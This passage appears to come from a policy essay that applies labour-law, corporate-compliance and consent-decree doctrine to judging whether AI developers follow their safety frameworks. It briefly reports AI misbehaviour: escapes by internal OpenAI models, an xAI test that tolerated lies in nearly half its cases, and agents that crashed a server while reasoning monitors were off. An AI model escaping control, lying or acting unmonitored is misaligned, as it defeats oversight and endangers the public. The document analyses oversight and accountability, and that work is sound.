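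The appeals court had to decide only whether the new panel's reading was reasonable, so its ruling does not rule out the first panel's reading. Both panels said they were applying the same test. An employer could have concluded from the 2021 decision that similar tactics were safe, and would have been wrong three years later.

### Would fixed duties work better?

Gross, Cullen and Hanslowe (1968), in *Good Faith in Labor Negotiations*, argued that the Board should abandon the totality test because it let the Board condemn an employer's behaviour as a whole when no single act was illegal, which gave employers little guidance. One of their examples was Reed & Prince, a maker of nuts and bolts that fought a union in 1937 with an abusive publicity campaign. The Board relied heavily on the campaign as evidence of bad faith. But the campaign was legal, so the Board could not order the company to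 stop it and could only urge its officials, in the paper's words, "to start thinking right".

They preferred fixed duties with heavier penalties. Each side would have to give notice before ending a contract, meet at convenient times, send negotiators with some authority, provide relevant information, make reasonable counterproposals, and be willing to sign a written agreement.

A determined employer could do most of what such a list requires without wanting a contract. Continental Insurance, for example, met the union 27 times and kept producing proposals. The Second Circuit therefore required the parties to "do more than merely go through the formalities of negotiation". The list also includes "reasonable" counterproposals, and someone has to judge what is reasonable.

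Labour law uses both approaches, and a regulator of AI companies probably should too. Fixed duties, such as finishing a test before release, are suitable for penalties because a company can tell whether it is about to break them. The totality of conduct is a better basis for deciding which companies to investigate, or for ordering a company to change its process.

### What happens after a finding of bad faith

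Even a clear finding of bad faith may achieve little. In 1961, workers at H. K. Porter's plant in Danville, Virginia, chose the United Steelworkers to represent them. The union had no office in the town and ran the area from about 85 miles away, according to an earlier appeal, *United Steelworkers of America v. National Labor Relations Board* (1966). The union wanted the company to deduct members' dues from their pay. The company already made deductions for insurance and charities, and deducted union dues at some of its other plants, but it refused to do so in Danville because it was "not going to aid and comfort the union". The Board found that the company's only aim was to prevent any contract.

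After further litigation, the Board ordered the company to accept the deduction of dues. The U.S. Supreme Court overturned the order in 1970, more than eight years after the union won the right to represent the workers. The Court left the finding of bad faith in place, but held that the Board can only make the parties negotiate, not accept a term, because the Act depends on freedom of contract. Justice William Douglas dissented, arguing that the Board should be able to impose a term in the rare case where an employer refuses it solely to avoid any agreement.

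Delay had also helped Reed & Prince. By the time the company lost its last appeal in 1941, the local union was inactive, and the national union then signed what Gross and colleagues called a substandard contract. A remedy this late would be almost useless against an AI developer, which might have replaced the model in question several times before the case ended.

SB 53 has a similar gap. It lets California penalise a company for breaking its safety framework, but does not let the state write a better one. However, lawmakers have less reason to protect a company's freedom to choose the terms of a safety framework than the terms of a private bargain over wages. They could let a regulator set a missing threshold, or decide who must approve a release, once a company had shown that it would not use its own process honestly.

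### Signs of a sham safety process

An assessor should first check whether the company broke a fixed promise, for example by releasing a model before finishing a promised assessment. As in *Katz*, the dates could prove the breach, and the company's motive would mainly affect the penalty.

If the company did everything on time, the assessor can look for signs of bad faith like those in labour cases. Each could have an innocent explanation.

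| Sign in bargaining | Equivalent at an AI company | Innocent explanation to check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Delay or arbitrary scheduling | Testers get the model two days before a fixed release date. | A technical fault held up every team. |
| Negotiators without authority | Safety staff cannot delay a release, and the people who can never see their results. | A senior manager reads the results and sometimes acts on them. |
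| Unreasonable demands | The company will delay a release only for proof of danger that no test could provide. | Specialists advised that weaker evidence would be misleading. |
| Bypassing the union | Executives approve a release without the committee named in the framework. | The framework allows this in an emergency, and there was one. |
| Withdrawn agreements | The company raises a threshold just after a model reaches it. | Staff had already found the threshold to be wrong and recorded why. |
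| An unsupported claim of inability | The company says a model lacks a dangerous capability but offers no data. | Publishing the data would help attackers, and the regulator can see it in confidence. |
| Statements away from the table | An executive tells investors that the date will hold whatever the tests find. | The tests had already finished, and the executive knew the results. |
| Concessions only after a charge | The company runs a missing test only after a regulator asks about it. | Staff had scheduled the test before the regulator asked. |

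These equivalents are analogies, and courts have not yet applied them to safety frameworks. As in Continental Insurance, several signs together could be persuasive, though one alone would usually prove little.

Regulators should pay particular attention to the authority of safety staff, as prosecutors do when they assess corporate compliance programmes. Safety staff do not necessarily need a veto. A head of testing may have to take results to the chief executive, just as a union negotiator may have to take an offer back to the members. But the tests cannot affect a release if the results never reach anyone who can stop it.

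An assessor could therefore ask which result would have delayed the model, and whether anyone wrote it down before testing began. If nobody can name one, the company was probably testing only to have a record of it. Like the Board's comparison between a proposed contract and no contract, this test does not require the assessor to decide how safe the model should have been. Just as an employer may lawfully refuse every concession, a company that has never delayed a release may still be acting in good faith, because its models may have passed.

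The rule in *Truitt* suits claims about dangerous capabilities especially well. If a developer avoids extra safeguards by saying that its model cannot help someone build a weapon, a regulator should be able to ask for the test results and treat an unexplained refusal as evidence of bad faith. PSAV could avoid disclosure by saying that it was merely unwilling to pay more, since the law did not require it to. A similar answer would help a developer less, because a typical framework requires safeguards once a model reaches a threshold. If the developer stops claiming that its model is below the threshold, it has to explain why the safeguards are not in place.

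### A negotiation with nobody on the other side

An important limit of the comparison with labour law is that a safety framework has no bargaining partner. Much of the evidence in these cases exists only because a union asked for records, made counteroffers, kept its own notes and filed a charge when talks failed. PSAV also benefited because the union did not press it harder. A developer should not get the same benefit if nobody had the chance to press it.

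The tolerance for hard bargaining also fits AI safety commitments poorly. The law lets employers refuse to compromise because Congress wanted employers and unions to set their own terms, and because a union can respond with a strike. A developer that resists its own safety promise is not bargaining with anyone. SB 53 left it largely free to decide what to promise, but if it promised an assessment, it has no right to do less than that.

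A regulator could partly fill the union's role by requesting test data in writing, proposing a specific extra test and recording the company's answers. The company might have good reasons to refuse, but it would have to give them at the time, before it knew which reasons it would need in court.

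## Testing whether a compliance programme works in practice

American prosecutors also have to judge companies without notes from an opposing party. When an employee commits a crime, the company often answers that it had a compliance programme, meaning policies, staff and controls for preventing such crimes, and that the employee ignored it. Under the U.S. Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024), prosecutors ask whether the programme is well designed, whether the company applies it earnestly and in good faith, and whether it works in practice. The answers affect whether they charge the company, how large a penalty they seek and whether they insist on an independent monitor.

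### What prosecutors look for

Prosecutors judge a programme's design by first examining how the company identified the crimes its business was most likely to produce. For example, a company that sells to foreign governments should watch for bribery and check its large government contracts more closely than its routine purchases. Prosecutors also check whether the company has revised its policies after its own failures and those of competitors, and whether employees can report problems confidentially.

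The Justice Department judges good faith by the resources and power a company gives its compliance staff, which prosecutors can check much more easily than a manager's sincerity. They compare compliance staff with other departments on pay, rank and access to senior decision-makers. They ask whether managers have refused requests for resources, and why, and whether the company has ever stopped or changed a deal because compliance staff raised concerns. They also compare the technology a company uses to find business opportunities with the technology it uses to find risks. These comparisons measure a company's compliance efforts against its own efforts elsewhere, an inward standard like the one in Johnson & Johnson's contract with Auris.

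Prosecutors usually examine a programme after something has gone wrong, which makes it hard to judge whether the programme works. The department accepts that no programme can prevent every crime, so it does not treat a single offence as proof of failure, and it gives credit to a programme that detected the offence. Prosecutors look for earlier warnings, such as audit reports or complaints, and ask why the company missed them. They also expect the company to investigate the underlying causes of the failure, known as a root cause analysis, and to make changes that address them.

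Judges apply a similar test when they sentence a company. Section 8B2.1 of the federal Sentencing Guidelines, which VictimLaw's *18 U.S.C. app. § 8B2.1* (2018) reproduces, calls for a programme "reasonably designed, implemented, and enforced" so that it is generally effective. The company needs written standards, board oversight, a senior person in charge, training, monitoring, a confidential way to report problems, incentives and discipline. It must also keep known wrongdoers out of positions of authority, respond properly to any offence and reassess its risks periodically.

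An effective programme takes three points off the company's culpability score, which sets the multiplier for its fine. Every company starts with five points, which puts the fine at one to two times a base amount. The three-point reduction lowers that to between 0.4 and 0.8 times, so on a base of $100 million the maximum fine would fall from $200 million to $80 million. In a review published in 2022, the Sentencing Commission found that only 11 of the 4,946 organisations sentenced since 1992 had earned this reduction. One likely reason is that prosecutors seldom charge a company whose programme impressed them. That makes the prosecutors' judgment, which they usually reach in private, more important than the judge's.

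In March 2026 the Justice Department issued its first department-wide enforcement policy for corporate crime, which covers all cases except antitrust, according to DLA Piper's *DOJ announces its first Department-wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026). The law firm Paul, Weiss reported that companies still have to analyse root causes and run effective compliance programmes based on their risks.

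### What a board has to find out for itself

Shareholders can also sue directors for failing to oversee the company. The leading case is the Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation* (1996). Caremark, a healthcare company, had paid about $250 million because of payments it made to doctors who referred patients to it. In approving a settlement of the shareholders' suit, Chancellor William Allen wrote that directors must try in good faith to ensure that the company has systems that give them timely and accurate information about its compliance with the law (McLaughlin and McGovern, 2020).

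Allen also made liability hard to prove by requiring a "sustained or systematic failure" of oversight. The Delaware Supreme Court adopted his approach in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006). Directors are liable if they never set up a reporting system, or set one up and consciously ignored it.

Before the Delaware Supreme Court decided *Marchand v. Barnhill* in 2019, few shareholder claims that directors had failed to oversee compliance survived an early motion to dismiss. Blue Bell Creameries, a large US ice cream maker, had a listeria outbreak in 2015 that killed three people and led it to recall all its products. A shareholder alleged that managers had received reports of listeria in its plants for years, while the board's minutes recorded no discussion of them.

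The directors answered that government inspectors regularly visited the plants and that the company was subject to extensive food safety rules. The Delaware Supreme Court held that nominal compliance with those rules did not show that the board had a monitoring system of its own, as Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) explains. According to JD Supra, the board had no food safety committee, no regular process for managers to report on food safety and no schedule for discussing it. The lower court had dismissed the case because it thought the complaint was about how well the company's reporting worked. The Supreme Court reversed because the alleged facts suggested that the board had no system at all. The case settled for $60 million in 2020 without any court deciding whether the allegations were true.

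In 2021 Vice Chancellor Zurn, who later decided the Alexion case, let a similar claim proceed against the directors of Boeing. Shareholders alleged that Boeing's board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety when two of the company's new 737 MAX planes crashed. The Boeing case settled for $237.5 million.

Directors of an AI developer could make the same mistake as Blue Bell's. SB 53 requires large developers to describe their internal governance, but staff could follow every step of a framework without the board ever hearing about a worrying test result. The *Caremark* duty would help only a little, because directors breach it only if they do almost nothing or knowingly ignore what they hear. A board whose safety committee met twice a year and received only good news might well meet this standard. A *Caremark* claim also belongs to the company, so people harmed by an unsafe model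 could not bring it themselves.

### The part of Boeing that compliance staff did not reach

Boeing's criminal case shows how a company can improve its compliance programme considerably and still leave out a dangerous part of its business. Two crashes of its aircraft, in Indonesia in 2018 and Ethiopia in 2019, killed 346 people. In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States because two of the company's technical pilots had deceived the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) about MCAS, flight-control software that could push the aircraft's nose down.

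Boeing admitted the facts under a deferred prosecution agreement, in which prosecutors file a charge but promise to drop it if the company meets the agreement's terms. Boeing agreed to pay about $2.5 billion, most of it to airlines. It also promised to run a programme for three years that would prevent and detect fraud "throughout its operations". No independent monitor would oversee the programme.

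On 5 January 2024, two days before the agreement's three-year term ended, a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight. In May prosecutors declared that Boeing had broken the agreement. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Government Status Report and Proposed Plea Agreement* (2024) gives their reasons. They accepted that Boeing had made real improvements by appointing its first global chief compliance officer in 2020, strengthening its annual risk review and training staff to be open with regulators. But Boeing had not sufficiently extended the programme to manufacturing and quality control. It relies on factory records when it certifies to the FAA that each aircraft is fit to fly, so false records could produce false certificates.

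Between 2021 and 2023, Boeing's own safety reviews found that doing assembly steps out of order could lead the company to deliver an unairworthy aircraft. Compliance staff took no part in those reviews. According to the prosecutors, senior executives prioritised moving aircraft through the factories over reducing the out-of-order work.

Boeing also received hundreds of internal reports about "stamping", in which workers confirm they have completed a task to specification. It responded with training and messages to staff, but did not test enough to find out whether these worked. In April 2024 it told prosecutors that false stamps at its 787 plant in South Carolina had made unfinished steps look complete. The employees involved did not understand the stamping policy.

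Asking each of the three questions would have revealed part of this. The programme's design did not fully cover the factories, compliance staff had no role in the safety reviews, and Boeing did not know whether its training had changed what workers did.

Boeing disputed the finding and said it believed it had honoured the agreement, according to AVweb's *DOJ Files Court Letter Citing Boeing For Settlement Violations*. No trial tested either side's account, because the agreement let prosecutors decide whether Boeing had breached it.

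In July 2024 Boeing agreed to plead guilty and accept a government-chosen monitor for three years. Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the deal that December, partly because it gave the court too small a role in choosing and supervising the monitor. Prosecutors then agreed to drop the charge in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2025), signed that May. Boeing agreed to pay a further $243.6 million penalty and $444.5 million to the victims' families, and to spend at least $455 million on compliance, quality and safety, including money it had already spent since July 2024.

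A compliance consultant replaced the monitor, and Fortune (2025) reported that Boeing could choose the consultant. Prosecutors pointed to "meaningful improvements" in the compliance programme and closer supervision by the FAA.

O'Connor dismissed the charge on 6 November 2025, although he agreed with the families that the deal did not secure the necessary accountability. *Judge O'Connor Grants the Government's Motion to Dismiss the Conspiracy Charge* (2025), a Volokh Conspiracy post by the families' lawyer, quotes O'Connor's summary of the government's position that Boeing's failure to reform itself justified a monitor, but that Boeing would now reform with "a consultant of its own choosing". O'Connor held that he could not refuse the dismissal merely because he disagreed with the government about the public interest. The Fifth Circuit appeals court held in *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026)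 that it had no jurisdiction to review the merits of his decision.

The prosecutors' assessment of the programme was detailed and fairly convincing. But their department also controlled the remedy, so Boeing avoided both a conviction and a monitor once the department changed its mind. A regulator of AI companies could reverse its position in the same way unless the law limited its power to settle.

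### When judges trust the structure

Prosecutors at least looked beyond Boeing's policies to its factories. In *When Organizations Rule*, Edelman, Krieger and colleagues (2011) found that judges in employment discrimination cases had become more willing to trust employers' policies. They sampled about 1,000 federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999 and looked for mentions of formal structures such as anti-discrimination policies and complaints procedures. They then coded whether the judge treated the structure as relevant to whether the employer had discriminated, and whether the judge deferred to it, accepting it as evidence of compliance without examining whether it worked.

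Over the period, judges increasingly mentioned employers' compliance structures, found them relevant and deferred to them. Deference was most likely when the plaintiff had little power, or when the legal claim turned on something the judge could not observe, such as the employer's motive. Edelman and colleagues argue that judges defer because employers and their advisers develop these structures, the structures become standard, and judges come to see standard practice as compliance. Something similar could happen with AI safety frameworks, which already have many parts in common. Deference does not prove, however, that a judge decided wrongly, because an employer with a complaints procedure may also have treated the plaintiff fairly. The sample also leaves out disputes that ended without an opinion.

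Krawiec's *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003) was harsher, finding little evidence that compliance structures reduce misconduct, although American law in many fields reduces companies' liability if they have "effective" ones. Courts struggle to tell an effective programme from a cosmetic one, so a company can buy the cheaper kind and get much the same legal protection. Krawiec warned that the law would then deter too little misconduct, while companies spent heavily on programmes that achieved little. She also pointed out that lawyers and compliance consultants help decide what vague legal duties require, and earn money from the procedures they recommend.

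Regulators still have good reason to look at structures, because they are quick to check. An assessor could find out in an afternoon whether a developer has a safety committee, but might need months to learn whether the committee ever changed a decision. The absence of a structure is also much stronger evidence than its presence. Blue Bell's lack of any food safety committee was a large part of the case against its directors, but having one would have proved little.

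Some structures do change conduct. Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly (2006), in *Best Practices or Best Guesses?*, studied 708 American workplaces between 1971 and 2002 to see which diversity measures put more women and black people into management. Diversity training and diversity evaluations for managers did little. Making particular people responsible for diversity, through a plan, a committee or dedicated staff, worked better and made the other measures more effective.

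Outside pressure also affects compliance. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied industrial sites covered by the Clean Air Act, some of which had promised to police their own compliance. Sites were more likely to follow through if regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and less likely if they had a poor record. These findings come from very different industries, but they suggest that an assessor should trust a framework that names the person who can stop a release more than one that relies on training, especially if a regulator inspects the company regularly.

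### Asking the three questions of an AI developer

An AI developer should already have most of the records needed to answer the prosecutors' questions.

| Question | Record to request | Reassuring sign | Worrying sign |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Is the framework well designed? | Dated versions of the company's risk assessment | Staff revised it after an incident at another developer. | It has not changed since the first framework, although the models have. |
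| Does the company apply it in good faith, with enough resources? | Safety teams' budget and staffing requests, with the replies | Managers gave reasons for refusals and treated product teams alike. | Safety budgets shrank as the number of releases grew. |
| Do safety staff have enough power? | Written objections to releases, and who overruled them | A senior person answered each objection before the release. | The person who overruled them earned a bonus for releasing on time. |
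| Does it affect releases? | Planned and actual release dates, with reasons for each delay or change | A test result led to a delay or an added safeguard. | Every delay had a commercial cause. |
| Does the company learn from failures? | Incident files, from the first warning to the final repair | Staff found the cause and tested the repair. | The same failure happened again after staff had training. |

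Counting how often managers overrule safety staff can mislead an assessor. If it has never happened, managers may be listening to the staff, or the staff may have given up objecting. Interviews and the safety team's turnover, which prosecutors also ask about, would help the assessor tell which. Overruling an objection can also be reasonable, if the person who made the decision understood the evidence and recorded why it did not justify a delay.

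The Boeing case also suggests looking for parts of the company that the framework barely reaches. A developer could test every model thoroughly before release while its researchers ran more powerful unreleased models with little supervision. California's case against OpenAI concerns this kind of internal work. Proof by the state that the company missed or ignored signs of earlier escapes would be strong evidence that its monitoring did not work. The safeguards OpenAI says it has since strengthened would count in its favour only if it had tested them.

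It is especially hard to tell whether a safety framework works when the disasters it is meant to prevent are rare. A large bank with good controls will catch some fraud every year, but a developer may never see its model help with a biological weapon, whether its safeguards are good or bad. A drill would provide better evidence than years without a disaster. Prosecutors already ask whether companies test their hotlines by following a report from start to finish. A developer could likewise enter a fictitious test result above one of its thresholds, then record whether the result reached someone with the power to stop the release, and how long that took.

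## Deciding how much compliance is enough: consent decrees

A company will eventually fail one of these drills, because no large organisation follows its own procedures every time. A thorough assessor will also find late reports and tests cut short, and must then decide which failures matter. American judges face this problem when they supervise consent decrees, which can contain dozens of requirements and last for decades.

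### Three decisions with different tests

A judge may have to decide whether to hold a party in contempt, whether the party has substantially complied, and whether to end supervision. Substantial compliance means achieving an order's essential purpose despite minor or isolated failures. These questions can have different answers. For instance, a prison may have done nothing that amounts to contempt but still be too far from full compliance for the judge to end the decree.

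| Decision | Main question | Who has to prove it | What good faith does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contempt | Did the party disobey a clear order? | The side alleging contempt, with strong evidence | It does not excuse a breach, though an honest and reasonable reading of an unclear order may. |
| Substantial compliance | Did the party achieve the order's essential purpose? | Usually the side asking the judge to change something | It supports good results but cannot replace them. |
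| Ending supervision | Has the party complied for long enough, and will it continue? | Usually the party that wants supervision to end | It is necessary but not enough. |

### Why good intentions do not excuse contempt

Judges use civil contempt to make a party obey an order, or to compensate the people its disobedience harmed. The side alleging contempt must prove it by clear and convincing evidence, a stricter standard than the balance of probabilities used in most civil cases.

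Once that is proved, good intentions are no defence. In *McComb v. Jacksonville Paper* (1949), a judge had ordered a company to obey federal wage law, and the company then used pay schemes that underpaid its workers. The lower courts found no wilful contempt and refused to make it pay the missing wages. The US Supreme Court reversed, because civil contempt exists to repair the effects of disobedience, which are the same whatever the company intended. The company could have asked the judge whether its schemes were lawful, but it decided for itself and took the risk of being wrong.

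A developer that is unsure what its framework requires could likewise ask the regulator before a release. But *McComb* supports corrective orders better than it supports penalties under SB 53, because a civil penalty is partly meant to punish.

Some courts do give weight to diligent effort. In *U.S. v. Com. of Mass* (Timbers, 1989), Massachusetts had agreed to improve a state hospital for mentally ill people, and had six months to provide one registered nurse for every 35 patients on each shift. It missed its staffing ratios. The judge found that the state had tried in good faith and refused to hold it in contempt, and the appeals court agreed. The exception is narrow, because the decree excused good faith failures caused by unavoidable circumstances. Independent monitors had also reported that the hospital was improving and that its staffing caused no serious problem.

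Prisoners in New Hampshire brought a similar motion two weeks before a court's supervision of their prison was due to expire. In *Laaman v. Powell* (1995), the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire ruled that diligent, good faith efforts would protect officials from contempt only if they resulted in substantial compliance. The court would judge compliance with the decrees as a whole, so violating a few paragraphs would not by itself decide the matter. Under this approach, a developer that tried hard to test a model but released it with the main tests unfinished would still be in breach.

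### The purpose test

The idea of substantial compliance comes from contract law. In *Jacob & Youngs v. Kent* (1921), a builder had promised to use one manufacturer's pipe in a country house but by oversight used pipe of the same quality from others. Judge Benjamin Cardozo held that the owner still had to pay, because the change did not defeat the purpose of the contract. He added that a builder who deliberately departed from the contract could not expect the same leniency.

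California courts apply a stricter test of substantial compliance to statutes. In *Stasher v. Harger-Haldeman* (1962), the state's Supreme Court said that substantial compliance means actual compliance in everything essential to "every reasonable objective of the statute". SB 53 uses only the word "comply", so a court would first have to decide whether substantial compliance is enough. If it is, a developer would find it hard to make up for an untested model by filing reports on time, because the test covers every reasonable objective.

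### The Los Angeles buses

The difficulty of measuring substantial compliance is clearest in *Labor/Community Strategy Center v. Los Angeles County Metropolitan Transportation Authority* (Silverman, 2009). In 1994, the Bus Riders Union sued the county's transport agency, alleging that it favoured trains used mainly by wealthier passengers over the buses that poor and minority residents relied on. The two sides settled in 1996 with a ten-year decree.

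To reduce overcrowding, the agency promised to limit the "load factor" on its buses, which is the number of passengers divided by the number of seats. The maximum was 1.35 by the end of 1997, 1.25 by June 2000 and 1.2 by June 2002, so on a 40-seat bus the limit would fall from 54 passengers to 48. The agency missed the 1997 target on 75 of 79 monitored lines. It argued in an earlier appeal that it had promised only its "best efforts", but the judges rejected this because the decree set precise figures and dates.

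Shortly before the decree expired in 2006, the riders asked for an extension. Using the same data, the riders put compliance with the 1.2 target as low as 9%, while the agency put it at 94% to 99%.

| | Riders' measure | Agency's measure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What counts as a failure | One overcrowded 20-minute period makes a line fail for the whole quarter. | Each 20-minute period passes or fails separately. |
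| What the figure can hide | How often a failing line was overcrowded | Which lines and times of day had the crowding |

If inspectors check a line 100 times in a quarter, and each check has an independent 3% chance of finding overcrowding, the line will pass every check only about 5% of the time. It would therefore usually fail the riders' measure while scoring about 97% on the agency's.

The trial judge found substantial compliance and let the decree expire. The Ninth Circuit upheld this by two votes to one. The majority accepted that the riders' measure came from the decree, but thought it could show only whether compliance was perfect. The agency had kept fares down for longer than it had promised, added more than 545 buses to its peak fleet and increased service by 1.2 million hours a year. The majority called the remaining overcrowding minimal in comparison. It also deferred to the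 trial judge, who had handled the case for years. The riders had the burden of proof because they wanted the extension.

Judge Marsha Berzon dissented, objecting that the agency had replaced the agreed measure with one it preferred, even though the decree called reducing overcrowding a "critical objective". The new measure averaged busy hours with quiet ones and good lines with bad ones, although the duty applied to every line. She also applied the agency's measure to earlier years and found that its score had barely improved, from 96.14% in the third quarter of 2002, a period when the agency had accepted that it was not in substantial compliance, to 96.38% in the same quarter of 2005.

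The majority did not answer that last point, and the point makes the finding on overcrowding hard to defend. The better argument for the result is that limiting overcrowding was one of several main duties, and the agency had done well on the others.

All three judges agreed that the agency was not in contempt of a separate order from 2004. That order required 145 more buses and 290,145 more hours of service a year, and the agency supplied both. The riders complained that 45% of the extra hours were outside peak times. Berzon thought this violated the order, but the order did not expressly limit the hours to peak times, and the majority held that the agency's reading was at least reasonable.

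### When supervision can end

The leading case on ending supervision is *Board of Education v. Dowell* (1991). Oklahoma City's schools had been under a desegregation order since 1972. In 1984, the school board returned younger children to neighbourhood schools, which left about half of the city's elementary schools more than 90% black or more than 90% non-black. The Supreme Court held that such orders are not meant to last for ever, and that a judge may end one if the board has complied in good faith for a reasonable period and has removed the effects of past discrimination as far as practicable. Justice Thurgood Marshall dissented, arguing that the order should remain while racially separate schools could return.

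In *Freeman v. Pitts* (1992), the Court allowed judges to end their supervision in stages. A Georgia school district had complied in areas such as student assignment and transport, but not in assigning teachers and sharing resources. The judge could stop supervising the areas where the district complied if it had shown good faith towards the whole order. A regulator could similarly reduce its checks on a developer's security once the developer had a good record, while still monitoring its testing.

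A short period of compliance is rarely enough. North Carolina officials asked to end a six-year order on processing benefit claims when it had been in full effect for little more than a year. In *Alexander v. Britt* (Motz, 1996), the Fourth Circuit, another federal appeals court, refused. In the two most recent months on record, 36 and then 20 of the state's 100 county departments had missed their targets. The officials relied on their good intentions, but Judge Diana Motz answered that "compliance demonstrates good faith", not the other way round. The order already allowed each department to handle 10% of some claims late, so the officials were asking for a second allowance. xAI's limit on dishonesty raises the same issue because it already allowed lies in almost half of the test's cases.

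Some decrees set in advance how long compliance must last. Seattle's police had to maintain full and effective compliance for two years. A judge started that period in January 2018, then found in 2019 that the city had fallen out of compliance on holding officers accountable. The decree did not end until 2025. Other decrees set a concrete goal. In *Rolland v. Patrick* (Neiman, 2013), Massachusetts had broken an earlier agreement to provide proper services for disabled people living in nursing homes. Under a new agreement in 2008, the case would end once the state had moved 640 of them into the community with suitable support and met its treatment duties to those who stayed. The judge dismissed the case in 2013, with both sides' consent.

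Calendar time is a poor measure of sustained compliance for AI developers, which may release several models in one year and few in the next. A regulator could instead require compliance for a set number of major releases, including at least one in which safety tests found a serious problem, because a company that has had only good results hasn't yet shown whether it will comply when doing so is difficult.

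### Great progress, but not enough

In Alabama, a judge refused to end a decree despite progress he called "monumental". Lawyers had sued the state's child welfare department in 1988 over its treatment of children with emotional or behavioural disorders, and the two sides agreed a decree in 1991. The department had to reform its practice in 67 counties, one group at a time. By March 2005, the court's monitor had approved every county and recommended a finding of substantial compliance.

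Judge Ira De Ment rejected the recommendation in *R.C. ex rel. Alabama Disabilities Advocacy Program v. Walley* (De Ment, 2005) because the monitor's own data did not support it. The monitor had generally approved a county when 85% of its ratings were acceptable. Later reviews of 15 counties found that only three still met that standard, and five had fallen to 25%. Those reviews covered 64 children, too few to prove much either way, but the department had the burden of proof. The number of children living away from their families had also risen, from 3,932 in 1995 to 6,175 in 2004.

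De Ment sorted the decree's thirty principles into five core purposes, then looked for evidence on each. He found good evidence only for protecting children from abuse, where social workers now reached 91.4% of reported cases within five days, up from 49% in 1997. The monitor had written that counties had the "capacity" to comply, but De Ment held that being able to comply is different from complying. He praised the department's good faith but denied its motion. The decree ended in 2007.

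The Los Angeles and Alabama judges applied much the same standard but reached different results, partly because Los Angeles's riders had to prove that compliance was insufficient, while Alabama had to prove that it was sufficient. Another reason is that De Ment considered each purpose separately, so success in one area could not make up for failure in another. His method is better for AI safety. The developer should usually have to prove its own compliance, because it holds most of the evidence.

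### Failures that cannot count as minor

An assessor using De Ment's method would identify the purpose of each duty in a framework, then ask how far a failure to meet it defeated that purpose.

| Duty | Purpose | Failure that could be minor | Failure that could not |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Publish changes to the framework | Let outsiders check the company's promises | The company publishes a change three days late. | Staff follow rules that differ from the published ones. |
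| Assess a model before release | Find dangerous abilities before the public can use them | A fault delays one test, but staff see the result before the release. | The company releases the model without the result of a critical test. |
| Protect the model's weights | Keep them from people who would remove the safeguards | An old account stays open but has no access to the weights. | Someone leaves a copy on an unprotected server, even if nobody takes it. |
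| Monitor agents during tests | Notice and stop dangerous behaviour | Logging stops for a minute in a harmless test. | Monitoring is off while agents skilled at hacking are running. |

Averages are especially misleading here. Suppose a company properly assesses 49 of 50 models and skips the last. Its compliance rate is 98%, but if the untested model has even a one in 1,000 chance of helping to cause an attack that kills 10,000 people, the expected number of deaths is ten. Late reports on the other 49 would probably cause none. In *Fortin v. Commissioner* (1982), which De Ment quoted, the First Circuit said that no percentage is safe in every case, because the answer depends on the interest at stake and how badly the failure affects it. A small rate of overcrowding on buses does limited harm because each overcrowded bus harms its passengers only a little, but one missed danger in an AI model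 could do most of the harm that the framework exists to prevent.

A failure on a critical safeguard could still be minor if other protections covered the same danger. For example, if a filter for weapons questions stopped working for an hour, the model's training might still have led it to refuse to answer them. But the company would need evidence from before the failure that the training was strong enough alone, and could not rely only on the fact that no harm occurred.

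A regulator could record every real failure of a critical safeguard as a breach, and reduce the penalty for a company that reported the failure promptly and fixed it. The reduction matters because treating every lapse as serious could encourage staff to hide failures. This approach would not require perfection, which no court expects and a company could reasonably object to. If a company promised a filter that stops 99% of dangerous requests, letting through the remaining 1% would not be a breach, though it may show that the company promised too little.

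### OpenAI's agreements with California and Delaware

The nearest equivalent to a consent decree for an AI company is the pair of agreements that OpenAI made with the attorneys general of California and Delaware in October 2025. State attorneys general supervise charities, and OpenAI began as a nonprofit. The company wanted to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, while its nonprofit kept control. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, accepted the plan in a signed *Memorandum of Understanding* (California Department of Justice, 2025). Delaware's, Kathy Jennings, issued a Statement of No Objection the next day (Delaware Department of Justice, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025). Bonta said OpenAI's concessions would ensure that "safety will be prioritized" (California Department of Justice, *Attorney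 General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan*, 2025).

Under the agreements, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide safety and security questions. The mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. A Safety and Security Committee of the nonprofit's board can require safeguards and halt the release of a model. The company must give the nonprofit the staff and resources it needs, and report publicly on its progress towards the mission at least once a year.

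No judge entered these terms as an order, so OpenAI cannot be in contempt for breaking them. Both attorneys general made their acceptance conditional on the terms and reserved the right to go to court. They would first have to prove a breach and win an order, and OpenAI could be in contempt only if it then disobeyed that order. Members of the public probably can't enforce the terms themselves.

In September 2026, critics of the restructuring published an assessment of 20 commitments, written by lawyers and campaigners at two advocacy groups (Not For Private Gain coalition, 2026). The coalition rated five commitments as compliant and presumed compliance on eight more, mostly because there was no public sign of a breach. It rated three as potentially noncompliant and one as partially compliant, and left the other three open.

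By count, OpenAI did fairly well, with 13 of 20 commitments kept or presumed kept. But some of those, such as keeping its headquarters in California, were much less important to safety. The three commitments it may have breached included the duty to consider only the mission in safety decisions, which the coalition regards as the most important concession, and the duty to give the nonprofit enough resources.

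The coalition based its doubts about safety decisions on the Hugging Face attack. The coalition reported that OpenAI staff had linked suspicious activity to the tests on 27 June but advised that stopping them "was not required". Agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI restarted the tests three days later. OpenAI has acknowledged that its monitors of the models' reasoning did not run on those tests. If so, this was a serious failure of a critical safeguard. But the failure does not prove a breach of this duty, which limits what directors may consider. An assessor would need board and committee records to learn whether directors made any of these decisions, and whether they took commercial reasons into account.

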